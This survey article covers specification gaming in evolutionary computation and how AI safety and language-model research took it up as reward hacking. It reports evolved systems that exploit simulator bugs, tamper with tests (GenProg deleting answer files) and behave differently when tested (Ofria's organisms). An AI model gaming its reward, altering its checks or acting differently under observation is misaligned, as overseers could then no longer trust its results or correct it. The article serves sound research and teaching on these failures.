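# Evolved systems that gamed their objectives, and what AI safety and language-model research took from them

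## How an evolved system can score well and still fail

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective set for a system without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give this definition in *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, and compare the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

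Evolutionary computation searches for solutions by copying, varying and selecting candidates over many generations, in imitation of biological evolution. Researchers who evolve programs, circuits and simulated creatures this way had known since the 1990s that a solution can earn a perfect score by exploiting a bug or a badly chosen measure, but they shared such cases mostly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 first-hand anecdotes of surprising results, many of them of this kind. In the same year Victoria Krakovna compiled a list of cases for researchers in AI safety, her own field, which studies how to build AI that does what its designers intend. Researchers who train language models later met the same failure and mostly call it reward hacking, which means earning high reward without producing the intended result.

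### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a loop. Take the task of evolving a simulated creature that walks.

1. The experimenter chooses a genome, meaning a data structure that describes one candidate. Here it might be a list of numbers for the length of each body segment and the strength and timing of each muscle. The program fills a starting population, say 300 creatures, with random genomes.
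2. The program builds the creature that each genome describes, puts it through a test and records a number.
3. The program ranks the population by that number, keeps the top fifth, say, and deletes the rest.
4. The program refills the population with copies of the survivors. It makes small random changes to the copies (mutation) and often splices two parents together (crossover). Then it goes back to step 2.

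The fitness function is the rule that turns a creature's performance into a number. Lehman and Clune's group liken it to a horse breeder's decision about which animals to mate. The comparison is good up to a point, but a breeder looks at the horse and would notice if it had won its race by falling over the finish line. A fitness function measures only what the experimenter wrote into it, so nothing else about the creature affects step 3.

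The objective an experimenter writes is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that the algorithm optimises in place of the outcome the experimenter wants. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a program evolved to predict who will repay a loan, with fitness measured as accuracy on past records. The lender wants efficient lending that stays within legal and moral norms, but a program can be very accurate while relying on a borrower trait, such as race, that the law forbids it to use.

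Step 2 usually happens in a simulator because physical trials are slow and expensive. Testing 300 creatures in each of 100 generations, at ten seconds a trial, would take 300,000 seconds for the trials alone, or about three and a half days without a pause, and most trials would need a newly built robot. Lehman notes that physical trials also risk damaging the robot and whatever is near it. Physics simulators often run much faster than real time, but they only approximate physics, and selection acts on whatever they compute, including the errors.

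### The tower and the crawler

Suppose the fitness function for walking is average ground speed, measured as the horizontal distance the creature's centre of mass travels divided by the trial's ten seconds. The figures below are illustrative, but Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 behaved much like the creature in this example.

Early in the run, one creature with a low body and two clumsy limbs drags itself 3 metres in the 10-second trial, scoring 0.3 metres per second. Another is a rigid tower, 12 metres tall, with no working limbs. It starts slightly off balance and topples. Its centre of mass starts 6 metres above the base and finishes on the ground about 6 metres to one side. A thin tower that starts one degree off vertical and pivots on its base takes a little under five seconds to fall, so the trial is long enough. The tower scores 0.6 metres per second, twice the crawler's score,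 so selection keeps the tower.

The problem gets worse over the following generations. Under this rule, a toppling tower of height *h* metres scores *h*/20 metres per second, so each extra metre adds 0.05, and a mutation can add a metre by changing one number in the genome. A better crawler needs limbs and muscle timings that improve together. Lehman and colleagues make the general point that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the outcome. A crawler that covered 8 metres would beat the 12-metre tower, but its clumsy ancestors may disappear from the population long before it can evolve.

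One repair is a longer trial. The tower falls only once, so over sixty seconds its average speed drops to 0.1, while the crawler's stays at 0.3. But every test then takes six times as much computation, and a tower of 36 metres would match the crawler again. A better repair is to let the body settle before scoring starts. The simulator switches off the muscles, lets gravity act until the centre of mass stops descending, and then starts the clock. The tower is already lying flat when the trial begins, so making it taller doesn't raise its score.

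| Trial | 12-metre tower | Crawler |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, clock starts at once | 0.6 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 60 seconds, clock starts at once | 0.1 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 10 seconds, clock starts after settling | 0 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

The final rule still doesn't contain the word "walk". The experimenter has removed one way of moving without walking, but the next run may produce another.

### Three kinds of fault

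In the tower's case, the fault was in the score, which measured something other than what the experimenter cared about. The simulator worked correctly. Real towers also fall over, and this one did move its centre of mass 6 metres.

An evolved system can also score well and still fail because the simulator or test is faulty. The score may be a sensible one, but the program computes it incorrectly. In a case included by Lehman and colleagues, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with low mechanical stress as part of the goal. Some controllers applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Low stress was a reasonable goal, and the fault that needed fixing was in the simulator's arithmetic.

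The third fault is an unintended regularity in the data. Kai Olav Ellefsen and two co-authors evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks ignored nearly all their sensory input. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could avoid mistakes by eating every other object. The scoring and the simulator were both correct, and shuffling the order of the objects fixed the problem.

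Sorting these failures matters mostly because each fault calls for a different repair, but some failures fit more than one category. For example, an evolved program that always returns an empty list will pass a test that checks only whether a list is out of order, and one could blame either the score or the test. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that extends the 2018 collection to the rest of machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort failures into flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy because reward and environment jointly specify a task. Krakovna and colleagues go further and treat a simulator bug as another false assumption in the specification, the same kind of error as designing a traffic-control system without considering that the routing software might have security holes. That is a reasonable way to think about a finished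 system, but when repairing an experiment, it still helps to know whether to rewrite the score, fix the simulator's physics or shuffle the data.

Economists and social scientists call this problem with proxies Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, ground speed is a fair guide to walking ability among creatures that already walk, but selecting for it fills the population with creatures whose speed doesn't indicate how well they walk.

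This is different from overfitting, in which a system memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the training and test scores in overfitting concern the same task, whereas in over-optimisation the system gets better at a proxy that is not quite the goal. That improvement holds on new examples as well as old; a tower, for example, would topple just as well on new ground. The food-and-poison networks are closer to overfitting, since their trick fails when the order changes.

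### Evolution without a score

Some experimenters do not write a fitness function. In artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media, systems such as Tierra and Avida run populations of small self-copying programs that compete for processor time and memory. Copying errors introduce variation. Programs that copy themselves successfully persist and the others disappear, as in natural selection.

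When digital organisms evolve without a set target, they can't score well and still fail. If "gaming" applies at all, it means defeating the experimenter's intent. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. The deletions acted as a selection pressure, much like a predator, and the organisms adapted to it. The result counts as a failure only relative to what Ofria was trying to study.

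### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

Most of the AI systems that safety researchers worry about learn by methods other than evolution. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to collect more reward over time. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random and eventually learns a sensible rule. An evolutionary algorithm typically scores each candidate over its whole lifetime and breeds from the highest scorers, whereas a reinforcement learner usually adjusts a single policy bit by bit. But both use a number in place of the goal, and both produce the same failures. Dharna and colleagues point to failures in reinforcement learning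 that closely resemble the toppling tower, and conclude that reward hacking does not depend on any particular optimisation method.

They also show why designers keep using proxies they distrust. To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Learning agents manage this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly reward the in-game score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

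With language models the goal is harder still to write down, since nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Training on human feedback gets round this in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In symbols, training maximises

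E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *π* is the model in training and *π*₀ is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and *β* sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because developers expect the reward model to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from.

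Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that gives some idea of when the error starts to matter. They split a set of human preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and then optimised a language model against one of the reward models. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other. The gap between the reward and what users want may open earlier, because both reward models learned from the same pool of judgements and the comparison could not expose any bias that the whole pool shared.

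Developers now also use verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs generated code against tests. This replaces the human judge with the kind of automatic test that people have used to evolve programs since the 1990s.

### Two ways to read the same case

In the evolutionary framing, cases like the tower are signs of evolution's creativity and practical lessons for experimenters. Lehman and colleagues take creativity to mean producing something both original and effective, and an exploit can be both. They therefore advise experimenters to distrust their own fitness functions, look for loopholes as an adversary would, and watch the simulated creatures instead of just reading their scores. An exploit can even help by exposing a bug that would otherwise have stayed in the simulator. The tone is often comic. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, for example, Sims offers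 a video of "bloopers" in which creatures cheat.

In the safety framing, these cases are evidence that objectives are hard to specify and that the danger grows as systems become more capable. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit where a poorer one would have found something closer to the intended solution, so specifying the objective correctly can matter more as algorithms improve. The tower partly supports this, because a search that could alter only the muscles, not the body, would not have produced it. But their argument allows for exceptions. When the intended solution outscores every exploit, a stronger search is more likely to find it.

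Much of the difference between the two framings comes from how easily someone can try again after a failure. In a simulation, Lehman observes, a bad fitness function wastes some time and computation, and the experimenter fixes it and runs the program again. A robot in an office full of people, or a system that decides on loans, may do harm on its first run. People who expect to deploy an evolved system therefore have less reason to find the tower funny than people who work only in simulators.

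Researchers in both camps use both framings. The 2018 collection of evolutionary anecdotes discusses AI safety, Krakovna and colleagues agree that gaming is a good sign when the aim is only to test an algorithm's power, and Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-wrote the 2026 sequel. Because of this overlap, it is hard to tell what the safety catalogues added, beyond a new audience, to stories that evolutionary researchers were already telling. It is also unclear which framing language-model researchers drew on when their own systems began to collect reward without doing the intended task.

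## First-hand reports of evolved exploits

Most stories about evolved exploits come from the people who ran the experiments, who often told them many years later. Lehman and colleagues gathered the stories by asking researchers in the field, and most of the experimenters in this section, including Sims, Feldt, Peter Krčah and Charles Ofria, are co-authors of the resulting paper. The original papers usually describe the version of the experiment that finally worked, so in several cases they give the task and the scoring rule, but the exploit appears only in the later account.

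### Creatures that drew energy from the simulator

Sims evolved swimming, walking and jumping creatures out of jointed blocks, with each creature's body and control network evolving together. He scored the walkers on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and they exploited this by growing tall and falling over. Some also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. To fix this, Sims added a settling period before the clock started, during which he switched off both friction and the creatures' muscles. Without friction, nothing pushes a falling body sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down and the fall gains no distance.

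To simulate swimming, he turned off gravity, added water-like resistance and scored speed. Speed was a reasonable measure, but the program computed fast motion incorrectly.

A physics simulator advances in small steps of time. Under the Euler method, which Sims used at first, the program takes a body's speed and acceleration at the start of a step and assumes that both hold until the end of it. The cost of that assumption is easy to calculate for a weight bouncing on a spring. If the weight has angular frequency *ω* (2π times the number of bounces per second) and each step lasts Δ*t* seconds, one step changes its energy from *E* to

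*E* · (1 + *ω*²Δ*t*²)

A real spring without friction would keep *E* constant. In a simulation with steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, which is hard to notice. If it bounces ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but they benefited from the same kind of error. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the surplus energy drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

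Sims had a good reason to start with the Euler method, which takes little computation. According to *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, which describes a later project of the same kind, he found the physics the hardest part of the code to write, and it took more than 95% of the processor time. The simulator he described in print in 1994 instead used a more accurate method that estimates its error at each step and shortens the step when the error is large. This change was presumably the repair.

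The jumping creatures exploited a different bug. When the corners of two of a creature's body parts touched in a certain way, an error in the collision-handling code threw the creature into the air. Lehman's group compares the results to impossibly strong grasshoppers. After Sims fixed both bugs, creatures evolved that swam and jumped within the laws of physics.

That same year, he wrote that any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He thought this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. He also warned that an experimenter may have to stop creatures from gaining speed by falling over. His 1994 publication thus described how evolved creatures exploit both faulty simulators and faulty scores, and gave a repair for the second, years before Feldt, Krčah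 or Cheney ran the experiments below.

"Inevitably" is a little strong, but it is understandable given how many creatures a run tests. Sims typically kept 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, so a long run involved about 30,000 tests. Suppose that one random creature in 10,000 triggers a certain bug. If every creature were an independent draw, the chance of at least one trigger in 30,000 tests would be 95%. Creatures are not independent, since most are slightly altered copies of earlier ones, and whole kinds of body may go untested. But one trigger is enough if the bug raises the creature's score, because that creature then leaves more offspring than its rivals, and many of those offspring will trigger the bug too.

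The same thing happened with soft bodies nearly twenty years later, in *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013). The team built simulated robots out of small cubes on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Some cubes swelled and shrank rhythmically, like muscle, and the others were passive and either soft or stiff. A robot's score was how far its centre of mass was from its starting point after ten cycles of swelling and shrinking. Each run evolved a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations, and the team did 35 runs for each set of conditions.

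To save computation, the simulator varied the time step with the number of cells in the robot's body. It used shorter steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer steps for small bodies. Robots of only a few cells evolved. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the floor before the program next checked for contact and pushed them out with an upward force. This force gave the robot energy that its muscles had not supplied. A cell moving down at one metre per second can sink one millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second, and ten millimetres in a step ten times as long. If the corrective force grows in proportion to depth, like a spring's, the longer step releases a hundred times as much energy. The robots vibrated against the floor and drifted quickly across it.

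To stop the exploit, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated. The 2013 paper mentions neither the exploit nor the repairs. It gives the score, the materials and the size of the runs, and then describes robots that gallop, inch along and hop.

### An aircraft brake and a ball of carbon

Feldt gave far more detail about his experiment in his research papers. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) wanted many different programs for the same job, hoping they would fail on different inputs and could outvote one another's mistakes. The job was to stop an aircraft that had hooked a cable across a runway (in the 2018 account, the deck of a carrier). After every 10 metres of cable, the program set the brake pressure for the next 10. Aircraft weighed between 4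 and 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program had to stop each one within 335 metres, without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 *g* or exceeding the airframe's structural limit.

The score was a sum of penalties, so a perfect program scored zero. For each of 25 test landings, the simulator calculated where the aircraft stopped and how large the forces were. Breaking a limit brought a heavy penalty. For example, if an aircraft ran past 335 metres, the program received 80% of the maximum penalty, and the rest depended on how fast the aircraft was still moving. A program that almost stopped the aircraft in time therefore scored better than one that had hardly braked.

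Feldt expected a slow search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator and found the overflow described earlier. When an enormous force was applied as the hook caught the cable, the simulator recorded it as zero.

The most energetic aircraft in the specification has 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy, so stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons, however the controller distributes it. A log that shows a stopped aircraft and almost no force must therefore be wrong, and a program could check for that after every simulated landing.

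Feldt's published results look like those of a working simulator. He tested 80 finished programs on 10,000 landings each. The best failed on 392 and the worst on 3,609, and the failures were concentrated in cases one would expect to be hard, such as light aircraft arriving very fast. Sims's lesson also applied to engineering software, and Feldt warned that the environment used to evaluate the programs must be free from errors because every program depends on it.

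Feldt later used evolved programs to find mistakes. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he evolved 400 controllers for the same brake and studied where they failed, to question the requirements. None of the 400 broke the limit on the cable, so he suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. That is a sensible inference, although anyone who knew about the overflow would first want to recheck how the simulator calculated the force. His doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), described an evolutionary search for software tests, which in a trial exposed faults in both a program and its specification.

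William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow, ball-shaped molecules known as buckyballs. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the evolutionary search favored arrangements for which the model calculated lower energy. The evolved solution had very low calculated energy because it put every atom at the same point in space.

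The physicists asked why his algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. Both questions were fair. A model of this kind can be accurate for every distance at which atoms actually sit and still be absurd at distance zero. One standard formula, the Buckingham potential, gives the energy of two atoms at distance *r* as

*A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶

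with *A*, *B* and *C* positive constants. As *r* shrinks to nothing, the first term approaches *A*, but the second falls without limit, so the formula awards infinitely low energy to atoms in the same place. Physicists who use it know to stay away from that region. Lehman and colleagues do not say which formula Punch's partners used, but the search plainly reached some region of this kind.

The physicists patched the model to forbid atoms from overlapping. The next run again produced very low energies, this time by violating another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. They may have been right to stop. If each repair uncovers another fault, the experimenter learns about the model but gets no closer to a new molecule, and cannot know in advance how many faults remain.

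### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposed a method for evolving a robot's body together with the neural network that controls it. When Krčah bred simulated creatures to jump, he first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, which got about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tall body has a high centre of gravity without jumping. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a motionless one-metre tower scores 50 centimetres, while a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres scores only 14.5.

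Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. In the next experiments, some creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krčah watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top, like a head. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up behind it. Because the foot was the block that had started lowest, the creature scored roughly the length of its own body without jumping.

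The 2018 account records no third score, but Sims had published one that would probably have worked. He measured the height of the creature's lowest part. If the program checks which part is lowest at every moment, the somersault earns almost nothing, because the head is near the ground when the foot is high. Krčah's rule differed only slightly, by following one particular block throughout. Sims's rule would still reward a creature that a collision bug had thrown into the air.

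Automatic program repair uses an even simpler score, the number of tests a program passes. Stephanie Forrest, Westley Weimer and their colleagues built GenProg, which evolves changes to a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. Programmers write such tests with human colleagues in mind, and a human asked to fix a sorting program would not usually discard the input.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved repair skipped the sorting code and always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained exactly the numbers in the input, a requirement that a human programmer would have taken for granted.

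In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although inspection showed that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every program in the population, so the one that deleted them gained no advantage over its rivals. This exploit did more damage than the tower, where selection still favoured one design over another, even if it favoured the wrong one. Without the answer files, the score could not distinguish a working program from a broken one, so selection had no basis for choosing between them.

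In the third case, the researchers capped the processor time each candidate could use, to stop programs from running endlessly. Some programs evolved to sleep indefinitely, which uses no processor time. A cap on elapsed time would have caught them. In all three cases the researchers changed the score or banned the behaviour, and GenProg then produced genuine repairs.

Even winning a game can be a flawed objective. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin that ended in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used an evolved neural network, and it won many games by opening with a move very far from the centre. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited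 the match.

The network could output such distant coordinates because its output units used an exponential function, which turns an internal value of just 14 into about 1.2 million. A program that stores the board as a full square grid reaching 1.2 million squares in both directions needs space for more than a trillion squares, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997. The students could have avoided the problem by storing only the occupied squares. They had designed for the distances at which people play, much as Punch's physicists had designed for the distances normally found between atoms.

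### Tests that gave the answer away

In the food and poison experiment described earlier, Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned before when it learns something new. They wanted to evolve networks that could learn. They presented each network with a series of objects, each several times, and rewarded it for eating food and punished it for eating poison. If mushrooms were always poisonous, evolution could build that fact into the network from the start, and the network would not need to learn anything. The researchers anticipated this shortcut, so they randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation.

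The experiment had a second shortcut, because food and poison strictly alternated. The best networks remembered only the result of the previous object and, after a reward, did the opposite next time. They behaved exactly as good learners should, so their scores didn't reveal the problem. It showed in their structure, which had almost no internal neurons or connections. Shuffling the objects removed the advantage, since a rule that simply alternates is right about half the time when food and poison are equally common and in random order.

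Ofria needed two attempts to fix the problem. His organisms could do better by performing computational tasks, which earned them extra processing speed, or by becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations. To study the second without the first, he used the separate test described earlier to delete mutants that replicated faster than their parents. Organisms then evolved that stopped replicating when they received the test's unchanging inputs. He noticed when replication rates in the main population, after holding steady for a while, began to rise again.

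He then drew the test inputs at random from the same range that the organisms met in the main population, so that they could not recognize the test by its inputs. This slowed the rise but did not stop it, because organisms evolved that performed the speed-giving tasks only some of the time, at random. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability *p* at each opportunity. It passes a single test by not performing the task, with probability 1 − *p*, and then performs the task in the main population with probability *p*. The chance that both happen is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the organism always or never performs the task and greatest when *p* is one half.

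Ofria finally solved the problem by abandoning the separate test. He recorded replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleted any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Replicating slowly at one moment no longer protected an organism, because deletion depended on how it actually replicated. This repair is more thorough than hiding the signs of a test, but it is only possible when the experimenter can watch everything the organisms do, as Ofria could.

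### Circuits, and solutions that are merely strange

Evolving physical hardware avoids simulator bugs, but it exposes the search to the hardware's surroundings. Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can change. The circuit had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. Thompson did not co-author the 2018 collection, so its account of his work is second-hand.

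The circuit worked only at the temperatures of Thompson's laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of the chip on which it evolved. When he disabled the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic influence between neighbouring parts, which a human designer would probably not have thought to use.

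The circuit did the job that Thompson had set it, however. It told two kinds of signal apart without exploiting a fault in the score. Lehman's group therefore counts it among the legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenter expected. A manufacturer who wanted to install the design in a thousand other chips would consider it a failure, since it might not work in any of them. But that failure resembles overfitting, because the circuit performed the right task under too narrow a range of conditions. Testing candidates on several chips and at several temperatures would have selected for a circuit that worked under a wider range.

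Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a stranger result in 2002 when they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave by itself. One of the evolved circuits instead acted as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from nearby computer equipment and passing it on. Thompson's circuit also depended on its surroundings, but it performed the intended function. Bird and Layzell's did not, even if its output looked right, because other equipment supplied the oscillation.

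A suspicious result can also turn out to be valid. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to pass on the correct one of several input signals. The evolved solutions seemed to contain too few rules to do this. The team expected to expose a bug in the scoring, but when they ran one of the solutions on every possible input, it was correct each time. It relied on the order in which the platform evaluated its rules, which made some of the expected rules unnecessary. Hodjat's problem was small enough to check completely, but a walking creature or an aircraft brake has far too many possible conditions for that. An experimenter can only test some of them and look for an explanation of how the design works.

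Sometimes evolution finds a valid solution in a broken simulator. David Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a robot arm that had to reach a point in the air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved arm still reached its targets by drawing its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that its momentum turned the whole robot. The bug made the task harder and did not inflate the score.

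By this standard, most of the cases in this section are gaming. The falling walkers, the twitching swimmers, the vibrating soft robots, the overflowing brake, the superimposed atoms, the standing and somersaulting "jumpers", GenProg's three tricks, the alternating eaters and the accidental radio all scored well without doing what the experimenter wanted. Thompson's circuit, Hodjat's rules and Moriarty's arm did what their makers wanted in an unexpected way. Whether the tic-tac-toe player gamed its objective depends on what one thinks the contest was for. Its distant opening was a possible move on an unlimited board, and its opponents crashed because of their own programmers' mistakes. It succeeded as a tournament entry, but that success revealed almost nothing about how well the network played tic-tac-toe. Ofria's organisms had no assigned task, so they count as gaming only in the looser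 sense that they defeated the experimenter's intent.

### What a case report can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that this kind of failure happens. It can also show how, and several of these reports are good evidence of the mechanism because the experimenters tested their explanations. Ellefsen's team thought that the networks were using the alternation, and removing it solved the problem. Ofria learned that his first explanation was only partly right when his first repair only partly worked. There is also video of Sims's and Krčah's creatures, and Sims has put his outtakes online. The evidence is weakest for details that rest on memory alone, such as who said what when the carbon atoms collapsed, but our understanding of the mechanism in that case does not depend on them.

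The reports can't show how often evolved systems exploit their objectives, because they give neither the number of runs in which it happened nor the total number of runs. Krčah's still-standing towers appeared "occasionally", which is about as close as any of these accounts comes to a rate. Lehman's group, who are well placed to judge, think a mismatch between the score and the experimenter's intention is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. Even if they are right about what causes most surprises, that doesn't tell us what share of experiments produces one.

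The stories are not a random sample either. People asked for surprising results are likely to send in their most striking ones, which makes exploits look more common than they are. Publication makes them look rarer, because researchers normally leave out the failed runs that came before a successful experiment. The soft-robot paper, for example, leaves out the time-step exploit. Cheney and colleagues archived the data, the code and all the evolved robots behind their published results, so someone could search that collection for exploits. But the robots that exploited the time step presumably came from earlier runs, before the repairs, and so would not be included.

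A third bias comes from how experimenters notice problems. Krčah looked more closely because scores had risen nearly tenfold, Feldt because good controllers appeared too soon, and the GenProg researchers because perfect programs appeared unexpectedly. An exploit that raised a score by 10% in the middle of a run would have looked like ordinary progress. Some such exploits may have ended up in published results, and no collection of remembered surprises could include them. Because these biases have opposing effects, we can't tell whether the stories overstate or understate the true rate.

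To measure it, researchers would have to define an exploit in advance, keep every run, and examine solutions with ordinary scores as carefully as suspicious ones. Program repair suits this better than walking creatures do, because a second, independent set of tests can check each repaired program. Later audits in that field did produce counts.

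## What evolutionary computation measured and how it responded

### Patches that passed their tests

GenProg's developers had reported that their program-repair system fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. Researchers reported similar success on the same benchmark for two related systems. RSRepair replaced the evolutionary search with a random one, and AE used no randomness.

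In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches, recompiled the programs and reran the original tests. They called a patch plausible if the patched program produced the right output on every test, and correct if it removed the defect. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. The table counts defects rather than patches because a system often produced several patches for one defect.

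| System | Search | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | evolutionary | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | random | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | deterministic | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | deterministic, deletions only | – | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

304 of GenProg's patches failed tests that GenProg had recorded as passed, because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which conventionally means "no error", and did not check the image it produced. For PHP, the test script was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch that damaged the interpreter could therefore also break the test script, and some crashes counted as passes. GenProg's developers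 had reported repairs for 28 PHP defects, but only 5 of those defects had a plausible patch.

Most of the plausible patches worked by removing code. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by disabling the feature. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow fired when it shouldn't. No test needed the check to fire correctly, so the patches removed it and reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

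Qi's group built Kali to test how far deletion alone would go. It could only remove a statement, force a branch to go one way or make a function return early, yet it matched or beat the other three systems on both measures. If a system that cannot write new code passes as many tests as one that can, passing them is poor evidence of a repair. The problem was not specific to evolution, since random and deterministic searches produced the same kind of patch from the same tests.

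Two of the auditors, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had built competing repair systems and so had some interest in the result. But the group supplied a test exposing the fault in every incorrect patch, so readers can run the tests rather than trust the auditors' judgement. The group also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to the program's behaviour rather than bugs. Without those, GenProg's success rate would still be under 3% (two out of 69).

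Qi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to improve the tests. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all incorrect. When they added a test for each of those two defects and ran it again, GenProg produced no patches.

When Sims repaired his score, he got creatures that walked. Here the repair removed the exploit, but the search found nothing to replace it. Qi's group offer two explanations. One is that the search could not reach a correct patch. GenProg builds its patches by deleting code and copying code from elsewhere in the same program. A later system's richer set of possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were also possible in GenProg. The other explanation is that the score gave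 the search too little guidance. For most of the defects only one test failed, so a program went from one failure to a perfect score in a single step, with no partial credit in between. Feldt's score, by contrast, gave brake controllers partial credit for almost stopping in time.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried adding automatically generated tests for 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests could change which patch a repair system produced, but they were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

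The best-controlled measurement came from *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers. The team collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a first-year class. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The course instructor wrote one set from the assignment, and an analysis tool generated most of the other from a correct solution. The researchers gave a repair system one set and held back the other to judge its repairs.

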